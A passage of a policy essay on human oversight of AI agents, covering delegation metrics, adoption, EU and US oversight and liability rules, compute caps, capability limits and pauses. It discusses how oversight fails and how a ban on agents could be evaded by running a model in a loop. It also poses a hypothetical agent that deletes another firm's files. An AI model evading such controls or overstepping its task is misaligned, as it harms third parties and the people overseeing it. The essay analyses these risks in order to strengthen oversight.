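chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ time horizon)ˢ)

Here *s* controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *s* is 1, an agent with a 27-hour horizon will complete about 90% of three-hour tasks and 98% of half-hour ones. The 2% failure rate on half-hour tasks matches the error rate in the pharmacy example, so an agent with a horizon of more than a day might still need checking on half-hour tasks.

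The Remote Labor Index is closer to a market test. Mazeika and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents real freelance projects in fields such as design, architecture and video, and asked evaluators whether the results were at least as good as the work a professional had delivered. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. The improvement is very fast, but a client who hired the agent would still have to find out which projects were good enough. The index is therefore much better evidence of how much work an AI could take over with a person checking the results than of how much it could do unchecked.

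Claude makes over 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase, but that figure doesn't measure how much control people keep. A company where engineers specify and examine every change could report the same figure as one where they approve every change without reading it. The figure is also a poor guide to other industries, since programmers can test most code with little effort and reverse many mistakes.

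The Anthropic Economic Index tracks how people use Claude. It counts a conversation as automation if the user hands over a task with little input, and as augmentation if the user and Claude collaborate. A 2025 edition classified 77% of business use through Anthropic's programming interface as automation, compared with about 50% of use on its consumer website. According to the March 2026 edition, augmentation had risen slightly on the website by February 2026, and automation had fallen sharply in the programming interface.

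That fall may have happened because coding work was moving to Claude Code, rather than because businesses were taking back control. Claude Code splits a job into many small requests and the index labels each one separately, so one delegated project can appear as many separate requests.

The index's categories also differ from augmentation and delegation as safety strategies, because a task can count as automation even when a person still decides what to do with the text. Asking Claude to translate a document counts as automation, even if the user reads every line of the translation before sending it. So does asking it to edit an email and then asking for a more casual version.

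The June 2026 edition gives no overall split, but it has a more useful comparison between products. Anthropic's researchers rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how much Claude decided for itself, and the average was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in its chat and office products. About two-thirds of the difference came from people delegating more on the same kinds of task. For example, a blog post typically took 13 rounds of conversation in chat but only one human prompt in Claude Code. Part of the difference remained among sessions that used the same model, so product design seems to affect how much people delegate, as Feng and colleagues' levels of autonomy would suggest.

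Some of the findings are evidence against Gwern's prediction. People who had used Claude for at least six months were less likely than newer users to delegate a whole task and more likely to refine the work with it. Their conversations were also more likely to succeed, by about four percentage points after adjusting for the task, model and country. In work typical of the best-paid occupations, Claude wrote more per turn, but users also took about 1.5 times as many turns as in the lowest-paid work. Long-standing users may differ from newer ones in ways the researchers couldn't measure. Still, people seem to be getting more involved with the AI on valuable work, at least in chat.

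### Where costly errors slow adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect delegation to spread slowly where mistakes have serious consequences. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing an AI method, building a useful product with it, and getting people and organizations to change how they work. Each stage can only move so fast, so a sudden improvement in models need not cause a sudden change in the economy.

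A review of about 50 uses of software to make decisions about individuals, such as by predicting crime or child abuse, found that most still relied on simple statistical methods that were decades old. More complex models are harder to test. For example, one input to Epic's sepsis predictor was whether a physician had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it could partly "predict" sepsis from the treatment for it. That input could not help warn a physician who had not yet noticed anything wrong.

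Learning by trial and error is also slow when errors hurt people. AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved by collecting data as they drove and learning from it, but this took more than two decades because each expansion had to be safe. Companies face a milder version of this problem with agents that book travel or answer customers.

Counting users can make AI adoption look faster than it is. By August 2024, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this with electricity, whose effect on productivity was not clear until nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor, and saw large gains only when they redesigned their factories around production lines.

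In Anthropic's interviews, companies said the most valuable uses of AI often involved reorganizing work around it, which fits this comparison. But Anthropic's own engineers changed how they worked within a couple of years, which suggests that the speed of adoption is much less constrained in software. Waymo's record shows that a machine can end up driving alone even after a long delay. Slow adoption gives people time to choose, but once a firm has rebuilt its work around agents, putting people back into each decision will be expensive.

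In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) question the idea that AI could replace human institutions altogether. They compare language models to markets and bureaucracies, which also organize relationships between people. A model draws on text that many people wrote, even if its user seems to be dealing only with a machine. Farrell and Shalizi expect imperfect AI to clash with imperfect institutions in messy ways, and they reject the prospect of a truly "post-human bureaucracy".

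One reason to agree is that much of a bureaucracy's work is settling disputes about what it should be doing. A benefits office could use AI to process claims in seconds, but claimants would still appeal, politicians would still change the rules, and someone would still have to answer for the result. This is a better argument against a bureaucracy with no people than against one where a few officials nominally supervise millions of automated decisions, and Kulveit and colleagues' worry applies to both cases.

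Customers can slow delegation if they are willing to pay for a person to be involved. The Swedish payments company Klarna said in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. A year later, it started recruiting people again so that customers could always reach one, and its chief executive admitted that cutting costs had lowered quality. But Klarna kept the AI, and offering access to a person on request is much cheaper than having people review every answer. In the pharmacy example, customers would have to pay at least $2 more per decision to keep the reviewer, and they would need a way to know that the reviewer was really checking.

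Insurers can have a similar effect without any customer noticing. In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude claims arising from AI. A firm without cover pays for more of the damage itself. If that raised the pharmacy's loss from $400 to $700 per error, a review would be worth $7 to the pharmacy, more than the $6 it costs. An insurer that covered AI errors cheaply would have the opposite effect, unless it required human review.

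## Rules and incentives that keep people deciding

Insurers can make delegation more expensive, but only a law can require every firm to keep a person involved. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes human review as the default safeguard in US policy on government AI, from the White House's national framework to state bills. Other proposals would restrict AI systems, make companies pay more for what their agents do, or fund tools that make human judgment better and cheaper. A single country can adopt most of these measures. The exception is limits on the most capable models, because a developer that accepts them alone may fall behind.

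### Duties of human oversight

The European Union's AI Act places its strictest duties on high-risk systems, including those used in hiring, asylum and criminal justice. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires companies that develop such systems, called providers, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it safely.

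Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight that suits a system's risks and autonomy, but it does not generally require anyone to approve each decision. A company could therefore delegate decisions and still comply if someone was watching the system and could step in. The rule is stricter for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can exempt police and border authorities.

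These duties do not apply yet. They start on December 2, 2027 for the listed high-risk uses, 16 months later than first planned, and on August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. The start was delayed partly because the European standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one of the standards. The law presumes that a company complies if it follows an official standard, so until the rest are published, each company has to work out for itself what effective oversight means. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the postponement only bought time.

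It is much easier for an inspector to check whether a stop button works than whether the person beside it is paying attention. Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, and Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, worry that providers will treat this as a duty to display a warning. They argue that a single bad decision will rarely prove bias, since the overseer might have made the same mistake unaided. Repeating the process as an experiment would usually cost too much. They expect courts to rely on experts who examine the records, for example by checking time stamps for signs that overseers rushed.

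Sometimes nobody knows what the right decision was. In one example, a provider's hiring software is supposed to select women at no less than 80% of the rate for men. It picks three of ten women and four of ten men, so the women's rate is only 75% of the men's. Picking one more woman would make the rates equal, so an overseer who lets the result stand may be biased towards the machine or may be sensibly cautious about such a small sample.

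Laux and Ruschemeier also point out that the Act mentions automation bias only in the provider's duties, while the organization using the system decides how many cases each overseer handles and how much training they get. They would hold both the provider and the organization responsible. This seems right, because even an excellent warning won't help someone who has to review 1,000 cases a day.

Some US states go further and reserve particular decisions for people. Since January 2025, California has barred health insurers from letting AI deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or another qualified professional must make those decisions. Insurers can still use software to speed up approvals, so the law focuses human attention on the decisions most likely to harm patients. In August 2025, Illinois banned AI from conducting therapy or making therapy decisions,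 with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. That law probably doesn't cover a general chatbot that people confide in but nobody markets as therapy.

A doctor can satisfy this kind of law by signing without much thought. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had used software to deny 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report. A regulator enforcing California's law would need records of how long reviewers spent and how often they disagreed with the software, as well as the name of the doctor who signed.

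European data protection law gives people some protection against important decisions made solely by automated means. A company might try to avoid the law by having a person sign off at the end, but courts can look past the signature to how the decision was made. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself count as the automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily.

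Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, made a more basic objection in 2022. He surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people can't do what the policies expect of them. He also argued that the promise of oversight makes faulty systems seem acceptable and lets agencies and vendors avoid blame. In 2016, for example, Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a commercial score that predicts reoffending. It did so partly because judges kept their discretion and would receive written warnings about the score, though the warnings didn't make it more accurate.

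Green would require an agency to show that an algorithm is suitable, and that evidence supports the proposed oversight, before the public or its representatives approve the algorithm's use. His objection is very strong against laws that only require a person to be present, because reviewers miss so many errors. It is weaker against a law that makes companies plant errors and report how many their reviewers catch, though none of the laws described here requires that.

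Oversight duties do not depend on rival companies agreeing with each other, because every company that sells in the same market has to obey them. A European rule also binds an American provider that wants European customers. But it does little about the agents a developer in California uses for its own research.

### Barring the most autonomous systems

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who directs the Future of Life Institute, proposes in his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human* that governments ban AI that combines high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. Companies could still build systems with one or two of these properties, such as Waymo's cars or a chat model that only answers questions.

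Like Gwern, Aguirre expects competition to force people to delegate, so he wants governments to act. In Keep The Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, he argues that no participant in a race between developers or countries can safely stop alone. He sees only four ways for the race to end: someone stops it, one side wins and stops the others, the sides destroy each other's ability to compete, or several of them reach superintelligence at about the same time.

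That also makes a ban harder to believe in, because the governments that would have to enforce it are in the same race.

Max Tegmark, the institute's president, describes the goal as tool AI, but unlike Karnofsky, he uses the term for any AI that people can control. A company would have to provide a quantitative guarantee of that control before release, much as makers of aircraft and drugs have to demonstrate safety. Critics replied that his definition includes controllable agents, so his advice amounts to "build AI safely" without explaining how. They also objected that a perfectly obedient assistant could write the code for a dangerous system if someone asked. Tegmark answered that reasonable standards would presumably ban completely unrestricted assistants and allow more limited ones.

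His definition has a practical advantage, because a regulator would not have to decide which systems are tools and which are agents. But nobody can currently give a quantitative guarantee for a general-purpose model, so the standard would ban such models until somebody could.

A ban on agents but not on the models they use would be very hard to verify, because a short program on a different computer can turn a model that answers questions into an agent by calling it repeatedly. An inspector who examined the model would find nothing different about it, and anyone who had downloaded a copy could add the program after the inspection.

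A company that keeps its model on its own servers can at least look for suspicious patterns, such as hundreds of requests in quick succession. Suppose it has 10 million customers after a ban and 1% of them are secretly running agents. If its detector catches 90% of these customers and wrongly flags 2% of the rest:

agents flagged = 0.90 × 100,000 = 90,000

others flagged = 0.02 × 9,900,000 = 198,000

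More than two-thirds of the flagged customers would be innocent. Banks, pharmacies and other businesses could help by refusing orders that no identifiable person had approved, but that would protect only the services that took part.

Aguirre's essay therefore relies heavily on caps on computing power. He proposes a maximum of 10²⁷ operations to train a model and 10²⁰ operations per second to run one. A modern AI chip performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second, so the second cap equals about 100,000 chips. At full speed, they would reach the training cap in about 116 days. A data center that size uses more than 100 megawatts and is hard to hide, so inspectors could check for very large training runs much more easily than for agents. The caps would not stop people from building agents out of smaller models, and those models will become more capable as training methods improve.

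### OpenAI's limits relative to people

On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed limiting AI's capability rather than its autonomy. They argue in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that wanting to keep people in control is a reason both to build AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, sets out their two principles. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's abilities grow. Before passing each threshold, a developer would have to show its safeguards were good enough. The first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

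OpenAI's preferred measure is perplexity, which Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed as a way to compare developers' models. It measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen:

perplexity = 1 ÷ (geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually came next)

If a model gives the next three tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model has a lower perplexity.

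A limit based on perplexity has an advantage over a computing cap, because perplexity falls when a developer finds a more efficient training method as well as when the developer uses more chips. But developers would have to test their models on the same text and adjust for the different ways the models divide it into tokens. OpenAI published results on its own private code, which is unlikely to have leaked into other companies' training data, but outsiders can't use that code to test rival models.

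A bigger drawback is that perplexity is a very poor measure of how much people have delegated to a model. A model has the same perplexity whether it answers a physician's question or runs a hospital's ordering system. Training by trial and error can also make a model a much better agent without making it better at predicting ordinary text. And perplexity scores don't show how far ahead of people a model is in planning or persuasion, so someone would have to connect the scores to tests of those abilities.

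Constantin writes that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules. In a short commentary, Downes (2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That fairly describes what a developer would have to do today, but requiring proof of safeguards could become a real limit if an outside body judged the proof.

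The proposal depends on agreement among rivals. Altman and Brockman want shared rules so that cautious developers do not fall behind, and they say OpenAI's training pause in September came "at a real competitive cost".

### Temporary restraint by a few developers

Permanent limits would have to bind every developer that ever became capable of building the forbidden system. A temporary limit might need to bind only the few that are ahead, for as long as it takes to solve a particular safety problem. Suppose each developer has a 1% chance of breaking an agreement in any month, independently of the others. Then:

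chance that the agreement holds = 0.99^(developers × months)

| Developers in the agreement | 6 months | 1 year | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 74% | 55% | 0.2% |
| 30 | 16% | 3% | Almost zero |

The table shows why the length of an agreement and the number of members matter so much, but its numbers are invented and real developers would not act independently, since one leaving might well lead others to leave. Inspections could lower the monthly risk, while a growing reward for cheating would raise it. A longer agreement can also require more members. If the next group of developers is nine months behind, five leaders can hold back on their own for nine months, but after that they need the next group's agreement too.

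If developers agree to build only tools that answer questions, people can use those tools to work on the safety of agents, which might shorten the restraint. A complete pause in training is easier to define and check, and it stops development further from the danger. But it would probably have to last longer, because researchers would get no help from better tools.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei calls a complete pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He proposes laws that would include speed limits on AI improving itself. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a small limit of this kind. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. The delay could become longer, according to *Anthropic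 CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026).

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares this to slowing from 90 kilometers an hour to 85 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that dangerous AI is six generations of models away, in which case the waiting periods would total only 84 days. As described, the promise also leaves Anthropic free to continue the research with its previous model. It will not give people much time to solve a hard problem, but it may show whether a company can follow such a rule and whether outsiders can verify that it has.

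Amodei's case for acting alone is that good practices spread. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in it. This could work for measures that are easy to adopt, such as a two-week wait, but is less likely to work for one that would make a company lose its lead.

In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain network Ethereum, proposed that governments prepare to cut the world's available AI computing power by 90% to 99% for one or two years at a critical moment. To enforce the cut, large AI chips would stop working unless several international bodies authorized them every week. This would need a great deal of agreement in advance, but mostly from governments and the few companies that make the chips. Buterin regards it as a fallback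 in case liability rules are not enough.

### Making companies pay for what their agents do

Liability rules leave companies free to delegate but make them pay for more of the harm. Under a negligence rule, a victim must show that the company took less care than it should have. If nearly every company in an industry has dropped human review, a court may decide that dropping it is normal. Under strict liability, the company pays for the harm however careful it was, so it still gains from any review that prevents more damage than the review costs.

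Aguirre would apply strict liability to systems that combine his three properties and exempt those that clearly lack one of them. A company could then avoid the extra liability by making its system narrower or less autonomous. The EU's revised product liability rules are broader. They cover software placed on the market after December 9, 2026, and let courts presume a defect when technical complexity makes proving one excessively difficult. Victims do not have to prove carelessness, but a harmful decision does not automatically count as a defect.

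The draft SAFE AI Act in the US Congress deals more directly with agents. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that the bill would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. For example, if a company told an agent to cut its computing costs and the agent deleted another firm's files, that firm might be able to sue the model's developer. The bill would also put government evaluators inside AI companies. Only one Republican supports it so far, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that another bill, the CLAIM Act, would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft from September that would give AI companies a duty of care but override state AI laws.

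Courts would need to find out what happened, so developers and their customers would have to keep records of the instructions, the agent's actions and any approvals. The parties will also dispute what "unintended" means. If an employee clicked "approve" before the agent deleted the files, the developer could argue that a person intended the deletion.

That defense would reward developers for adding reviews that protect nobody. Suppose an agent causes $1,000 of damage to outsiders in one job out of 100, or $10 per job on average. If an approval moves the liability to the customer, the developer saves $10 per job by adding an approval button, even if the people pressing it never catch an error. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because they take the blame for a system they barely controlled. After one of Uber's self-driving test cars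 killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver but not the company. She had been looking at her phone, and later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

A better rule would keep the developer liable unless the developer could show that the reviewer had enough time and information to catch the error. The law could also require developers to carry insurance against disasters too large for them to pay for.

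Within a country, liability doesn't depend on an agreement among rivals, because a competitor that drops human review faces the same lawsuits. Liability is harder to enforce against a foreign developer that has no assets in the victim's country.

### Payment rules in medicine

Health insurers and public programs can favor human or automated decisions by choosing what to pay for. Since 2021, American clinics have had a billing code for autonomous retinal software such as IDx-DR, which made this kind of delegation easier to afford. A payer that wanted to keep physicians involved could instead pay for each documented review.

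But paying for human involvement does not guarantee that it helps. In the early 2000s, Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, began to pay extra when radiologists used software that marked suspicious areas on mammograms, and most American screening centers adopted it. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) compared about 625,000 mammograms read with or without the software. Radiologists found 85.3% of cancers with it and 87.3% without it, so the software Medicare had paid extra for did not improve detection.

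A payer can avoid repeating this by running a trial first and paying extra only for tasks in which the physician improves the result. It could also pay for outcomes, such as controlled blood pressure, and let clinics decide how to use physicians and AI. That would be less biased against autonomous AI, but clinics might avoid the sickest patients unless the payer paid more for patients with greater needs. Payers can make these changes without waiting for rival AI companies or other countries, but the changes wouldn't affect patients who pay for a cheap AI service themselves.

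### Funding tools for human reasoning

Governments and philanthropists can also make augmentation more attractive by paying for better tools. In *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), published by the Oxford research organization Forethought, Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt urge funders to speed up AI that helps people forecast, judge evidence, negotiate and check that others are keeping an agreement. They think the order in which abilities arrive matters, because a forecasting tool is more useful before a crisis than six months into it. Funders could collect specialized training data, design tests and prepare likely users, so that each tool is ready soon after models become capable enough to run it. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt recommend concentrating on tools that companies would otherwise build late or not at all.

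Some of these tools could make the other measures easier. For example, two rival developers might refuse to show their training plans to each other's inspectors but agree to let an AI examine the plans and report only whether each had kept its promises. They would first have to agree that the AI was trustworthy.

Buterin's "d/acc" is a broader program for speeding up technology that helps defenders more than attackers and does not concentrate power. The "d" stands for defensive, decentralized and democratic. One of his examples is Community Notes on the social network X, where users write corrections to misleading posts and rate each other's corrections. The software combines the ratings and shows a correction only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it as helpful. Anyone can inspect the code. One weakness is that a note often appears only after the misleading post has spread.

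A funder can support these tools without anyone else's agreement, and they remain useful if other developers build agents anyway. The risk is that funders pay for tools that nobody uses, or that feel helpful without improving decisions, as may have happened with some of the cyborgism projects. Funders should therefore insist on tests that compare people using the tool with people working alone and AI working alone, and that include cases in which the tool is wrong. A tool that helps people recognize misleading arguments may also help someone write more convincing ones.

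Better tools can also change a company's incentives without a new law. The online pharmacy in the earlier example dropped a $6 review that saved it only $4. If a publicly funded tool let the reviewer do the same check in half the time, the review would cost about $3, and the pharmacy would make more money by keeping it. The reviewer would still have to contribute something, because a tool that could do the whole check alone would give the pharmacy a new reason to remove the reviewer.
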